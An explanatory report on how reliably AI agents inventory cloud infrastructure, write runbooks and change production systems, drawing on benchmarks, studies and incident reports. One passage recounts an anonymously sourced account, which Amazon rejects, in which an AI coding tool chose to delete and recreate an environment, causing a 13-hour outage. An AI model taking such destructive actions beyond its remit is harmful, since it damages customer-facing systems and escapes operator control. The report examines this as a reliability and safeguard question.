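# Reliability of AI agents that document infrastructure and change production systems

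## Infrastructure, its documentation and the agents that work on it

Infrastructure means the servers, networks, databases and storage on which a company's software runs. Site reliability engineers keep it available. They answer alerts, repair faults, install new versions and document how everything fits together. Companies now hand parts of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, such as shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) or a cloud provider's interfaces, and reading the results before calling more. Agents list what a company runs, draft the instructions that engineers follow when something breaks, and change live systems. Their reliability depends on the task and on whether a person or an automated check can stop a mistake before it affects customers.

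### A small online shop

An imaginary online shop that sells garden tools illustrates most of the vocabulary. Its web service is a program that shows pages, takes orders and stores them in a database. The web service also puts a short message on a queue, a waiting line for jobs that can run a little later. A second program, the worker, takes messages off the queue and sends the confirmation emails. Every night, a scheduled job makes a backup by copying the database to separate storage. Researchers test agents on similar systems. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that do reliability work, uses two demonstration shops with 11 and 20 services and a train-ticket site with 41.

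Production is the systems and data that customers depend on. Staging is a copy of production where engineers try out changes first. It is usually smaller and filled with test data, such as made-up orders. The two use the same program names and similar addresses so that staging is a fair test, but this also makes it easy to run a command in the wrong place.

The shop's engineers keep text files that declare which servers, networks and databases should exist, and a tool such as Terraform creates them from the files. This practice is called infrastructure as code, and the engineers rarely create servers through a cloud provider's website instead. Before Terraform changes anything, it can print a plan that shows what it would create, alter or destroy. The plan can be important even for a one-line edit. Terraform can change some database settings in place, but changing others forces it to destroy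 the database and create an empty one, and the edited line looks equally harmless in both cases.

Suppose an engineer doubles a database's memory by hand on a busy Saturday and forgets to update the Terraform file. The resulting difference between the file and the running system is called drift. It causes no trouble until Tuesday, when a colleague applies an unrelated change and Terraform reduces the memory to the amount still listed in the file. Terraform's plan would have listed the reduction, so a colleague who read the whole plan could have noticed it before applying the change.

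Two kinds of document help people work on infrastructure. An inventory lists resources, their owners and the connections between them. In the shop, it would show that the worker depends on the queue, and that nobody owns an old server which still costs money every month. A runbook, which Microsoft calls a troubleshooting guide, gives the steps for carrying out an operational task or dealing with a fault. The steps for late emails might be to check whether the worker is running, restart it, and phone its developer if the queue has not shortened after ten minutes. Documents are as prone to drift as Terraform files.

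When a change goes badly, the quickest remedy is often a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. For the web service, this can mean reinstalling yesterday's version, which takes minutes. The database is harder to roll back because restoring last night's backup also erases every order customers have placed since.

### Why changes deserve the attention

Serious failures were common before agents arrived. *How to Fight Production Incidents* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examined the causes of high-severity incidents in Microsoft Teams, a cloud service with hundreds of millions of users. Satarin (2023) goes through the study's figures in a talk of the same name. They cover 152 incidents with a complete postmortem, the written review that follows an outage. Code bugs and configuration bugs together caused 39.5% of these incidents. The shop examples in the table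 are illustrations and do not come from the study.

| Root cause | Share of incidents | What it might look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 27.0% | The new checkout page rejects every discount code |
| Dependency failure | 16.4% | The outside company that processes card payments stops responding |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% | A server fails under load |
| Deployment error | 13.2% | A new version reaches only half of the web servers |
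| Configuration bug | 12.5% | The web service sends its messages to the wrong queue |
| Database or network | 10.5% | The database refuses new connections |
| Authentication failure | 4.6% | An expired certificate locks the worker out |

The 39.5% figure is a rough measure of how many incidents begin with a change someone made. It leaves out deployment errors, which are changes that went wrong on their way into production, and including them raises the share to 52.7%. But both figures may also count incidents that didn't follow a recent change, because a bug can sit in the code for months before an unusual order triggers it. The configuration bugs seem to have been mostly recent, since engineers ended 47% of those incidents with a rollback and only 21% by correcting the setting. However, the sample included only about 19 such incidents, so those percentages represent nine and four incidents.

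The sample comes from a single company's service and excludes about 35% of incidents because they lacked a complete postmortem. A later Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), attributed 21.5% of incidents to code bugs, so the proportions vary with the service. Still, Tian and colleagues use the 2022 breakdown to decide which faults to inject into their demonstration shops. No plausible correction would make changes a minor cause of incidents, so an agent that changes production is doing the kind of work that causes a large share of them.

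Rollback was the most common remedy, at 22.4%, and nearly 80% of all the incidents ended without a fix to code or configuration. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, Microsoft's own summary by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, applies the 80% only to incidents caused by code or configuration bugs, but the arithmetic in Satarin's slides uses the whole sample. Poor documents and procedures delayed the response in 10.5% of cases.

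### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model produces text, including requests to use a tool. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, context and permission prompts. Anthropic describes Claude Code, a coding agent, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

Suppose the shop's on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to answer alerts, tells an agent that confirmation emails are late and asks it to fix the problem. The loop runs roughly as follows.

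1. The model proposes a command that counts the messages in the queue. The harness runs it and gets back a number, 48,000.
2. The harness appends this output to the text so far and sends everything to the model again, a step that OpenAI describes in its account of Codex, its own coding agent.
3. The model asks for the worker's log, and the harness fetches it. The last lines record that the worker ran out of memory and stopped.
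4. The model proposes a restart with a higher memory limit, and the harness carries it out.
5. The model asks for the count once more. The number is falling, so the model writes a final answer in place of another request, and the loop ends.

The model's only information about the shop is the text that the harness sends. If the log is cut off too early, or the harness adds a wiki page that is two years out of date, the model generates its next command from incomplete or outdated information.

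The most obvious point for human approval is just before execution, when the harness shows the proposed command and runs it only if the engineer agrees. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of settings, from confirmation of every action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to fully autonomous execution. A team can also put the approval earlier, by agreeing on the steps before the loop starts, or later, by letting the agent edit only the Terraform files and having a colleague read the plan before anyone applies it. An engineer who is watching can interrupt at any point. None of this helps much if the screen doesn't show what the change will do. Someone who sees the command that applies a Terraform change, but not its plan, cannot tell whether it will enlarge the database or delete it. Permissions are a separate control, because they limit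 what a command can do even after a person has approved it.

### Reading, writing and the timing of harm

In the example above, counting messages and fetching a log only read the system. Restarting the worker changed the shop's state, so it counts as a write. Tian and colleagues make the same distinction among the 19 tools in their benchmark. Some let the agent read alerts, logs, measurements and source code. Others restart services, add capacity, roll back versions or change settings, and those calls pass through a layer that checks the target, limits the number of actions and records forbidden ones. An agent that can only read will not delete the shop's orders, although it can still slow a live database with a heavy query and may find passwords in a log.

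An agent that drafts a runbook reads the system and writes text, so a wrong sentence breaks nothing that day. The harm comes later, when a person or another agent acts on it. Amazon has described an outage in its online store in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. The extent of AI's part in Amazon's recent outages is in dispute. Fortune (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting for which the document was written. Even by Amazon's own account, though, an unmaintained page contributed to the online store outage.

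A wrong command takes effect immediately. The Decoder recounts another Financial Times report, in which four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. They said engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, carry out changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon rejects this characterization, and the sources are anonymous, so the case illustrates how such a failure could happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

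The difference in timing affects which safeguards can work. A team has days or months to find a mistake in a runbook, but until someone finds it, each new reader can repeat the damage. Checks on a command are useful before it runs, and afterwards the team depends on rollback and backups.

### What it means for the work to be reliable

Two measures, correctness and completeness, cover most of what a reader needs to know about a document. Correctness is the share of its statements that match the running system, and completeness is the share of what it should contain that it does contain. If the shop has 20 resources and an agent's inventory has 18 entries, of which 17 are right and one describes a server that no longer exists, correctness is 17 out of 18, or 94%, and completeness is 17 out of 20, or 85%. Readers need both measures because an agent can raise correctness by leaving out whatever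 is doubtful. *AutoTSG* (2022), a study of feedback on Microsoft's troubleshooting guides, found that about 32% of the comments concerned missing information and about 11% concerned wrong information. These are shares of complaints and may not reflect how common each problem is, since gaps may be easier to notice than errors.

A change needs four questions. Suppose the instruction is to delete the old test database.

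- **Right action.** Did the agent delete something, as the engineer intended, or did it only switch the database off?
- **Right target.** Was it the old test database, or a newer one with a similar name?
- **Right scope.** Did the agent remove that database only, or also the storage volume that held the backups?
- **Lasting effect.** Is the result still in place next week, with nothing left half-finished?

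The first three closely follow Ji and colleagues, who compare the state of a test system before and after each run. They record whether the agent performed the intended action on the intended object, whether it touched a wrong object, and whether it went beyond the minimum scope. A run can pass the first check and fail the third, for instance when the agent deletes the correct item with a command broad enough to delete others too. Broader commands have a larger blast radius, which is the amount of damage possible if the action goes wrong.

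*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of infrastructure tasks, distinguishes repairs that work now from repairs that last. Depending on the task, its checks cover the immediate result, behaviour under continued load, the state after a restart, and whether the agent has cleaned up after itself. In the shop example, if the agent raised the worker's memory limit only in the running program, emails would go out again this afternoon but stop at the next restart. The agents tested passed fewer durability checks than functional checks, and even fewer cleanup checks.

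All of these measures yield averages, and a high average success rate per step can hide frequent failures of the whole task. If each step of a ten-step migration succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99^10, or about 0.904. The migration then fails nearly one time in ten, and one with 50 steps fails about four times in ten. For the ten-step migration to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Real steps are seldom independent, however. One misread address can spoil all ten, which concentrates the failures in fewer runs, and a check after each step can catch an error while it is still easy to fix. The calculation therefore gives a rough idea of the size of the problem, but it can't predict how often a particular agent will fail.

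Counting the best of several attempts can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent that succeeds in 70% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in three tries, but only a 34% chance of succeeding all three times. Gao and colleagues report a best-of-three figure but caution that it does not estimate reliability in unattended use. A software developer can throw away two bad drafts, but the shop has only one production database to migrate.

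Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions vary, predictability of failure, and safety, by which they mean a limit on how bad a failure can be. Their formula for consistent outcomes takes the success rate p on each task, computes (2p − 1)², and averages over the tasks. Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time can therefore score differently. An agent that always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth scores 1, while one that fails at random in one run out of ten on every task scores 0.64. A team could use the first agent by giving the tenth task to a person, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

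Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere cannot offset any decline in safety. Under their safety formula, an agent that behaves safely in 99% of tasks and causes the worst class of harm in the other 1% would still score 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99, which looks excellent on a chart.

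## Taking an inventory of running infrastructure

Listing what a company runs is a natural early job for an agent, because it needs only read access and most later work depends on the result. Omissions can do more damage than false entries. Muth and Margraf (2026) note in *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* that a server missing from the inventory used for a security plan is likely to go without updates and monitoring too, whereas a false entry is easy to delete.

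### Where the entries come from

Cloud providers keep no central record of everything a customer has running, according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025). Each type of resource has its own interface, and a program can query a server's state only if that server is already known to exist. Teams therefore combine several sources.

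| Source | What it contributes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud interfaces | The current settings of each resource | Regions, accounts and resource types that nobody queried |
| Audit logs | Who created or changed a resource, and when | Resources that nobody has changed since the oldest surviving record |
| Configuration files | The intended settings, and links between resources | Whatever people created by hand |
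| Network traffic | Connections that programs really use | Links that carry no traffic during the measurement |
| Bills | Anything that costs money, including forgotten servers | Free resources, such as access rules, and most connections |

Configuration files are the easiest source to read, but they rarely cover all the running infrastructure. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) cites a survey by Firefly in which only 6% of practitioners reported complete coverage. Firefly sells tools that find the missing resources, so it has an interest in a low figure. Scanning every cloud interface fills many of the gaps, but Yang and colleagues point out that a scan needs repeated calls for every region and resource type. Those calls can exceed the provider's limits, and the scan detects changes late.

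Network traffic is the best evidence of which programs depend on which, provided the measurement lasts long enough. *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) compares four mapping tools, including its own, on three demonstration applications with 16 to 34 known dependencies. On the simplest network, every link the tools reported was real. But on one application no tool found more than 79% of the links, partly because some services exchanged no traffic during the experiment. An afternoon's measurement at the garden shop would similarly miss the connection between the nightly backup job and the database.

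Address translation, in which network equipment rewrites the addresses on passing traffic, caused worse errors. When this happened outside the monitored machines, a tool called Coroot found at most 19% of the real links, and more than half of the links it reported were wrong. Ripple, the researchers' own tool, attaches an identifier to traffic before it leaves the sending machine. It found 71% to 100% of the real links and reported no false ones.

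### Collecting, merging and dating the entries

The agent should collect all this with credentials that let it list and describe resources but not change them. The inventory will omit anything those credentials can't access. If they cover only two of the company's three cloud accounts, the list can look complete even though the third account is missing.

The next step is to merge duplicate entries. The shop's database may appear under a long identifier in the cloud interface, as "orders" in the Terraform files, as a network address in the traffic data and as a line on the bill. Merging by the provider's identifier is safest, because it stays the same for as long as the resource exists. Different resources can share a name or address. If staging and production each have a database called "orders", merging by name removes one of them from the inventory. Landau and colleagues show how programs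 on two different machines can have the same internal address.

Each dependency needs a note of the evidence for it, such as a reference in a Terraform file or traffic measured on a given day. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, propose a fuller record for CloudWeaver, a system they are building to coordinate agents. Its central map records each resource's identifier, owner, current state and history of who changed it and why. The map also labels the links between resources by type, to distinguish a disk attached to a server from a server that sends data to another.

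Owners are harder to establish. The audit log may name the person who created a server, but that person may have left the company. Old work tickets can help show who worked on a system, but they are weaker evidence of what it connects to and can mislead an agent about its technical structure. In the industry case study *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI* (2026), a model drew up an architecture from a company's tickets and presented the division of work among staff as a boundary in the software.

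Every entry should show when the agent last confirmed it, because parts of the list go out of date within minutes. A system that adds servers automatically during busy periods may have 20 more by lunchtime. An O'Reilly article in which engineers describe an inventory agent they built recommends listing the program that runs on such servers but not its individual copies.

### What an agent adds to a discovery script

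A discovery script makes the same calls each time and saves the results in a database. An agent can also interpret what it finds. If it finds a server called "mailtest-old" with a monthly charge and a log that ends in March, it can suggest that the server is left over from an email test and that someone should consider removing it. A script can do this only if its programmer anticipated the case.

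The O'Reilly article describes a case from the engineers' pilot in which a developer had deleted a payment program but left its entry in the inventory. A simple script would delete the entry for any program missing from the list of running software, even if it was missing only because a request had timed out. The agent proposed removing the entry only after it found a record of the deletion in the event history. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, since a programmer could add the same check to a script in an afternoon. The agent has an advantage in cases that nobody anticipated, but the article gives no measurements of how often it handles those correctly.

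Fixed rules can work well when the cases are known. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, describes tfdrift, a program with more than 60 rules that rank drift by severity. Across more than 150 sets of Terraform files, filtering by severity removed 73% of the alerts and kept 94% of the changes relevant to security. The test included no agent, so it doesn't show whether rules or agents do better, but rules like these take little compute and give the same result every time.

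An agent can also mistake a failed query for an empty result. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) altered one of an agent's monitoring tools so that it returned blank text without an error message. The agent's success at detecting faults in a test system fell from 50% to 40%, and its success at locating them fell from 22.2% to 11.1%. The paper's alternative system, also called RIVA, must check each property with two different tools before reaching a conclusion. With a faulty tool, it completed 50% of the tasks, against 27.3% for the ordinary agent. It did worse when all the tools worked, completing 43.8%, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide.

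The precaution is still sensible for inventories. If a query returns no servers in Frankfurt, the agent can check the bill for Frankfurt charges before recording the region as empty.

### How accurate the results are

No published study appears to have given an agent read access to a live cloud account and scored its inventory against a known list. Muth and Margraf come closest, but their agents worked from the documents of RecPlast, a fictitious manufacturer that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security created as an example for security audits. Its files include an expert inventory of 134 items, from laptops and applications to rooms, with 881 dependencies between them. Correctness and completeness have the same meanings in the table as before.

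| Model | Items: correctness | Items: completeness | Links: correctness | Links: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.2% | 43.9% | 69.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.7% | 51.5% | 38.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39.8% | 53.4% | 34.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 41.4% | 57.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.7% | 55.2% | 51.7% | 36.0% |

Even the best model missed more than 40% of the items. The correctness figures for items understate the agents' accuracy, because they count as errors the items that the experts had left out, and Muth and Margraf traced all of these back to the company's documents. An auditor they interviewed welcomed the extra items, since people often overlook small connected devices.

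The models often supplied false links that are common in other companies, for instance by assuming that a web server uses a particular kind of database. The system's safeguard against invented links checked only that the component at the other end existed, so it could catch a link to an imaginary database but not a false link between two real machines. The scores may also be too high. The paper counts 251 exact matches for GPT-5 mini, which would be 28% of the 881 dependencies, but it reports 61.5%.

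Most of these models are small, and all are well behind the strongest now available, so a current agent would probably do better on the same files. But RecPlast's documents are unusually tidy, and Muth and Margraf expect lower scores on real company data.

Studies of architecture diagrams have found similar trouble with links. *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (2026) asked a model to work out from written requirements which services communicate. The model found 84% of the links in the reference design, but only 48% of the links it drew were correct. With worked examples in the prompt, the figures rose to 95% and 72%. In the ticket study, repeated runs differed mainly in the links. A team could therefore run its agent twice and focus on checking the links that appear in only one run, though this would miss mistakes that appear in both.

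Neither study tested diagrams of a running system. *CIAO* (2026) generates diagrams of how software is deployed, but it reads only the code repository, so the diagrams show what the files would create rather than what is running. A team could make its own measurement with the scoring method in *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026), which matches a generated diagram against a reference and counts missing components, invented components and wrong links. The method also includes the share of components with no links, which doesn't require a reference.

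### Writing manual changes back into the files

An inventory will reveal drift, such as the memory the shop's engineer added by hand, and somebody then has to update the Terraform files. Terraform can detect altered settings on resources it already manages, but it can't detect a server someone created through the provider's website. Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Amazon Web Services built an agent called NSync to find both kinds of change and write them into the files. NSync relies on the provider's audit log, because every change goes through the provider's interfaces, whether it comes from Terraform, a typed command or a website.

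1. NSync discards log entries that only read the system and keeps one entry for each series of retries. In the largest test project, a log held about 3,700 calls on average, of which about eight changed anything.
2. A model labels each remaining call as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment, and notes the resource's identifier. The names of the calls can be misleading. `CreateTags`, for example, creates no resource and only updates an existing one.
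3. Fixed rules reduce the labelled calls to lasting changes. A server that someone created and then adjusted six times becomes one creation, and attaching a disk and detaching it again cancel out.
4. A model edits the Terraform files. It can't test its edits by applying them, since that would alter the live system, so it uses a read-only report of the resources that still differ from the files. It also reviews its own edits from time to time to see whether they still serve the purpose.
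5. After a successful run, the agent can save notes about the project for later runs.

To test NSync, the researchers started with 763 of Amazon's published runbooks and kept 90 that describe suitable changes, such as turning on logging or closing a network port. They added some changes of their own and applied all of these changes to five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources. For each scenario, a model wrote correctly altered files, and the researchers applied these from a separate workspace, which left the original files out of date in a known way. An answer passed only if Terraform's plan, checked against the known result, proposed no changes except to start managing new resources.

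The comparison agent had the same audit records and the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ordinary tools for editing files and running commands.

| System | Success on a single attempt | At least one success in three |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync without saved notes | 76% | 95% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The comparison agent often failed because it read Terraform's ordinary plan, which treats the files as correct and proposes to undo the manual change, and then concluded that applying the old files would fix the drift. The read-only report in step 4 accounts for much of NSync's advantage. Without it, success in three attempts on one project fell from 98% to 60%, close to the comparison agent's 57%. The saved notes helped less consistently. On another project, single-attempt success was 65% with them and 70% without.

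The paper's abstract reports 97%, but that figure counts the best of three attempts. The single-attempt rate of 80% is closer to what a team would experience, though even that includes some easy cases. In 127 of the 372 scenarios, the researchers had already reversed the changes, so an agent that left the files alone should pass. If NSync passed all 127, its single-attempt success rate on the 245 scenarios with lasting drift was about 70%. The researchers also left out changes they couldn't reverse, such as enlarging a disk, and tested only Terraform on Amazon's cloud.

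A more basic limitation is that NSync treats every manual change as one to keep. If an engineer opened a network port for an hour of testing and forgot to close it, NSync would write the open port into the files, where it would look intentional. Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted changes from unwanted ones to future work. Until then, a person has to do it, preferably someone who can ask the engineer what the port was for.

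No published study seems to have repeated the 372 scenarios with newer models, and later work addresses other problems. RIVA focuses on detecting drift when tools are unreliable. Li and colleagues object that NSync acts only after the files and the cloud have diverged, and that two agents can interfere with each other before then. In their example, one agent tries to delete a server permanently while another is replacing it. Depending on the timing, the first agent may delete the replacement, or the second may restore a server that should stay deleted. CloudWeaver would check each operation against a shared, current map before it reached the provider. This seems the better long-term design, but it requires every change to go through the new system, whereas a team can use audit logs with the tools it already has.

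### Proposing entries without writing them

Agents that make this many mistakes shouldn't edit the inventory directly. The engineers in the O'Reilly article use what they call a staging pattern, in which the agent writes a list of proposed changes, called a staged difference. A person or a program with fixed rules reviews the list, and only approved changes enter the inventory.

For the shop, one night's list might contain three proposals: add a storage volume that appears on the bill, change the owner of the worker, and remove a test server. The agent gives its evidence and the date beside each. The reviewer accepts the storage volume at once, since the cloud interface shows it exists. The agent guessed the new owner from a ticket, so the reviewer asks the person concerned. The agent proposed removing the test server only because a query didn't return it, so the reviewer rejects the removal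 until the audit log shows the deletion.

Permissions should separate proposing a change from approving it. The engineers also instruct their agent not to delete records without positive confirmation, but a model can misinterpret an instruction or fail to follow it. Their agent's tools can only create proposals, so a bad deletion takes effect only if someone approves it. Automatic approval is reasonable for routine additions that a second source confirms, and it lets reviewers concentrate on removals, owners and inferred links.

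The article reports no error rates for the pattern. How much protection the pattern offers depends on how carefully people review the agent's proposals, and reviewers who get a list of 400 every morning will soon approve them without much reading. Review also does little to catch omissions, because the reviewer sees only what the agent proposes.

### Estimating what is missing

Two sources can give a rough idea of how many resources are missing from both. Suppose the cloud interfaces yield 180 resources, the audit log yields 150, and 135 appear in both lists. The audit log therefore contains 135 of the 180 resources that the interfaces found, or 75%. If it contains the same share of all resources, its 150 entries are 75% of the total, and the total is 200. As a formula:

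estimated total = 180 × 150 / 135 = 200

The merged list holds 195 resources (180 + 150 − 135) out of an estimated 200, so about five are missing and the list is about 97.5% complete. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The calculation assumes that a resource missing from one source is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. In practice, sources often share gaps. Suppose the shop also has a forgotten cloud account with 40 resources, and the agent can't access its interfaces or its log. The real total is now 240, but the three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 200. Actual completeness is 195 out of 240, or 81%. Shared gaps make the estimate too low because the two lists can agree well on the infrastructure they both cover while both omit the rest.

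Poor merging has the opposite effect. If the agent fails to recognise ten of the matching pairs, the overlap falls to 125 and the estimate rises to 216, while the merged list grows to 205 because it counts ten resources twice. False entries also distort the result, so the team should first check a sample of the list for resources that don't exist.

Running the same agent twice is a poor substitute for checking a second source. Two runs with the same credentials might each find 180 resources and agree on 178, which gives an estimated total of 182 no matter how many accounts they both failed to reach. It is better to compare sources with different gaps, such as the configuration files and the bill. The list of accounts should come from whoever pays the cloud provider, since an agent can't search an account it hasn't been told about.

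## Writing and updating runbooks

An inventory shows that the shop has an orders database and who owns it, but an on-call engineer also needs a runbook that explains what to do when the database's disk is full. Runbooks seem to help. *AutoTSG* found that urgent incidents at Microsoft took about 13 hours to resolve on average when engineers had opened a linked guide, and about 19 hours otherwise. *Nissist* (2024), which describes a Microsoft assistant built on such guides, reports a 60% reduction. Neither comparison proves that the guides saved the time, because engineers tend to write guides for familiar faults, which are quicker to repair anyway.

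### What a usable runbook contains

A runbook starts with its trigger (the alert or symptom it addresses) and its scope (the systems it covers). The preconditions list what the engineer needs before starting, such as access rights or a recent backup. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, recommends giving an exact command and its expected output for every step, so that engineers can tell whether the step worked.

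*SRE Runbook Template*, from an engineer's personal website, adds a rule that the engineer should stop and call for help once a time limit passes, a check fails or access is missing. Under this template, a runbook also includes how to reverse a repair that makes things worse and who may approve the reversal. The *runbook template* from Optum, an American health-services company, includes a table of commands for confirming that the repair succeeded. A runbook also needs an owner and the date of its last review, because engineers shouldn't trust commands of unknown age during an incident.

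The table below is a short runbook for when the shop's disk fills up. The disk holds the orders database and the sales reports that the shop exports every night. The last column shows whether an agent could find the content in existing records or would need to ask someone.

| Part | Runbook text | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The alert "orders database disk above 90%" | Records |
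| Scope | The production orders database only, not the staging copy | Records |
| Preconditions | Access to the server, and a backup less than 24 hours old | Records for the access, a person for the backup limit |
| Step 1 | Run `df -h /data`. Expect usage above 90% | Records |
| Step 2 | Run `du -sh /data/*` to see which folder has grown | Records |
| Step 3 | If the exports exceed 40 GB, move those older than 30 days to archive storage. Expect usage below 80% | Records for the command, a person for the limits |
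| Step 4 | Otherwise, add 50 GB to the disk through Terraform. Expect a plan that alters one disk and destroys nothing | Records |
| Step 5 | After step 4, extend the file system onto the new space. Expect `df` to show 50 GB more | Records, if anyone wrote it down |
| Stop conditions | Phone the database engineer if usage passes 97%, if the plan would destroy anything, or after 20 minutes. Never delete files from the database folder | A person |
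| Rollback | Copy the exports back from the archive. Nobody can shrink the disk again | Records for the command, a person for the warning |
| Success test | Usage stays below 80% after the next nightly export, and a test order goes through | A person |
| Owner and date | The database engineer, who last tried the steps on 3 September | A person |

An agent can copy the alert's name from the monitoring settings and the commands from old tickets. But it can't find out that the accountant needs the last 30 days of exports, because nobody has ever deleted them, so there is no complaint on record. Tickets seldom record what an engineer decided not to do, or why, so an agent is most likely to leave stop conditions and warnings out of a runbook.

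### Turning past incidents into guides

*FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage system that writes troubleshooting guides from engineers' discussions in incident records.

1. The system collects incidents that engineers have resolved since its last run, and skips any with fewer than six comments from engineers.
2. It removes formatting, automated messages, uninformative short comments and duplicates, which cuts the text by 35% to 40%.
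3. A model sorts the comments and summarises each incident. It looks for 13 kinds of information, including commands, the reasons for trying them, the people the engineers contacted and the checks that confirmed a repair.
4. The model groups similar incidents and writes a guide with sections on symptoms, diagnosis and mitigation.

Unnikrishnan and colleagues require the model to copy every command exactly from an engineer's comment. If a comment mentions a restart without giving the command, the guide must record the restart and note that the command is missing. The rule is sensible, but they rely on the prompt and a checklist to enforce it, and they don't report how often the model breaks it. A short program could check compliance by comparing the guide's commands with the comments.

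A command copied exactly can still be wrong for the next incident. It may contain the name of the server that failed in March, or an engineer may have tried it without success. Copying also misses any step that nobody wrote down. For example, an engineer who enlarges disks every month might extend the file system out of habit but mention only the enlargement in the ticket.

The researchers surveyed on-call engineers about the guides and received 26 complete responses. The paper gives the clarity score out of five, so a top-two rating is presumably a 4 or a 5.

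| Question | Responses | Mean | Top-two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it easy to read and follow? | 26 | 3.46 | 61.5% |
| Are the steps in a logical order? | 26 | 3.08 | 42.3% |
| Is it factually accurate? | 26 | 2.92 | 42.3% |
| Is it complete? | 26 | 2.62 | 23.1% |
| How satisfied are you overall? | 26 | 2.58 | 19.2% |
| Would you adopt it with minor edits? | 13 | 0.23 | 0% |

Eleven of the 26 engineers (42.3%, 95% confidence interval 25.5% to 61.1%) gave the guides a high rating for accuracy. Unnikrishnan and colleagues read this as a sign that most guides are technically correct, but fewer than half of the engineers gave that rating. The ratings are also opinions, and the researchers didn't have anyone use a generated guide to resolve an incident.

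The adoption question must use a different, unstated scale, because a mean of 0.23 is impossible when the lowest score is 1. If the engineers answered yes or no, scored as 1 and 0, that mean implies that three of the 13 said yes. The 0% for top-two ratings would then be uninformative, since nobody could have answered 4 or 5. The adoption result would still be poor, because ten of the 13 engineers would have declined to use the guide even after minor edits.

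The paper also reports a net promoter score of −100, the lowest possible on this measure of whether people would recommend a product. This may be a calculation error. The usual formula counts every rating from 0 to 6 out of 10 as negative, so if the researchers applied it to a five-point scale, even a perfect rating would have counted as negative.

Unnikrishnan and colleagues also conclude that FixItFlow consistently writes better guides than GPT-4o does without special instructions or data cleaning, but they give no ratings for GPT-4o's guides. They report that engineers resolved incidents with linked guides 2.3 times faster than incidents without them, but the paper doesn't show that FixItFlow wrote those guides.

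*SiriusHelper* (2026), which describes a support assistant for Tencent's data platform, adds two useful checks. A model first discards tickets whose problem was intermittent, unsolved or fixed only with a temporary workaround. The system then drafts a procedure three times from the same ticket and accepts it only if the drafts agree closely enough on the cause. Otherwise it refers the ticket to an expert. As with repeated inventory runs, all three drafts can share an error, such as one in the ticket, and comparing the causes doesn't test the procedure's steps.

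Tencent's engineers tested the assistant on 100 difficult support cases. It diagnosed 73% correctly with its collection of 679 procedures and 63% without it. This is better evidence of usefulness than a satisfaction survey, but experts wrote some of the procedures, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the generated ones.

### Defects in existing guides, and what agents can do with them

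Guides written by agents should be compared with guides written by people, which have many faults. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 92 guides that nine Microsoft teams used often. Two annotators read each guide line by line and recorded anything that would hinder an agent. Most of these defects would also hinder a person.

| Kind of defect | Share of all defects | Typical example |
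|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | 37.4% | A step doesn't describe the action, or depends on a condition nobody can measure |
| Faulty database query | 27.2% | A query still contains the time range of an old incident |
| Unclear data | 20.4% | A step needs a value but doesn't explain where to get it |
| Poor layout | 9.9% | The formatting makes a step hard to find |
| Unclear sequence | 5.1% | The engineer can't tell which step comes next |

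These are shares of the defects, so they don't show how many guides had a defect. The leftover time ranges are a risk for systems like FixItFlow, because copying commands exactly would carry the same defect into the new guide.

The researchers built TSG Mentor, a tool that uses a model to mark likely defects and suggest corrections. It found 78% of the defects that the annotators recorded, and 85% of its warnings were correct. The tool is useful for a first pass, but a guide with no warnings may still have defects.

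Mao and colleagues then converted guides into a form an agent could execute. A model draws each guide as a diagram with a box for every step and arrows between them. In the disk runbook, an arrow would lead from step 2 to step 3 if the exports exceed 40 GB, and another to step 4 if they don't. The guide's author checks the diagram. The model also converts each database query into a small program with blanks for details such as the server name, so the agent doesn't have to rewrite a query that may be 100 lines long. When an incident occurs, a scheduler follows the arrows and gives an agent one step at a time.

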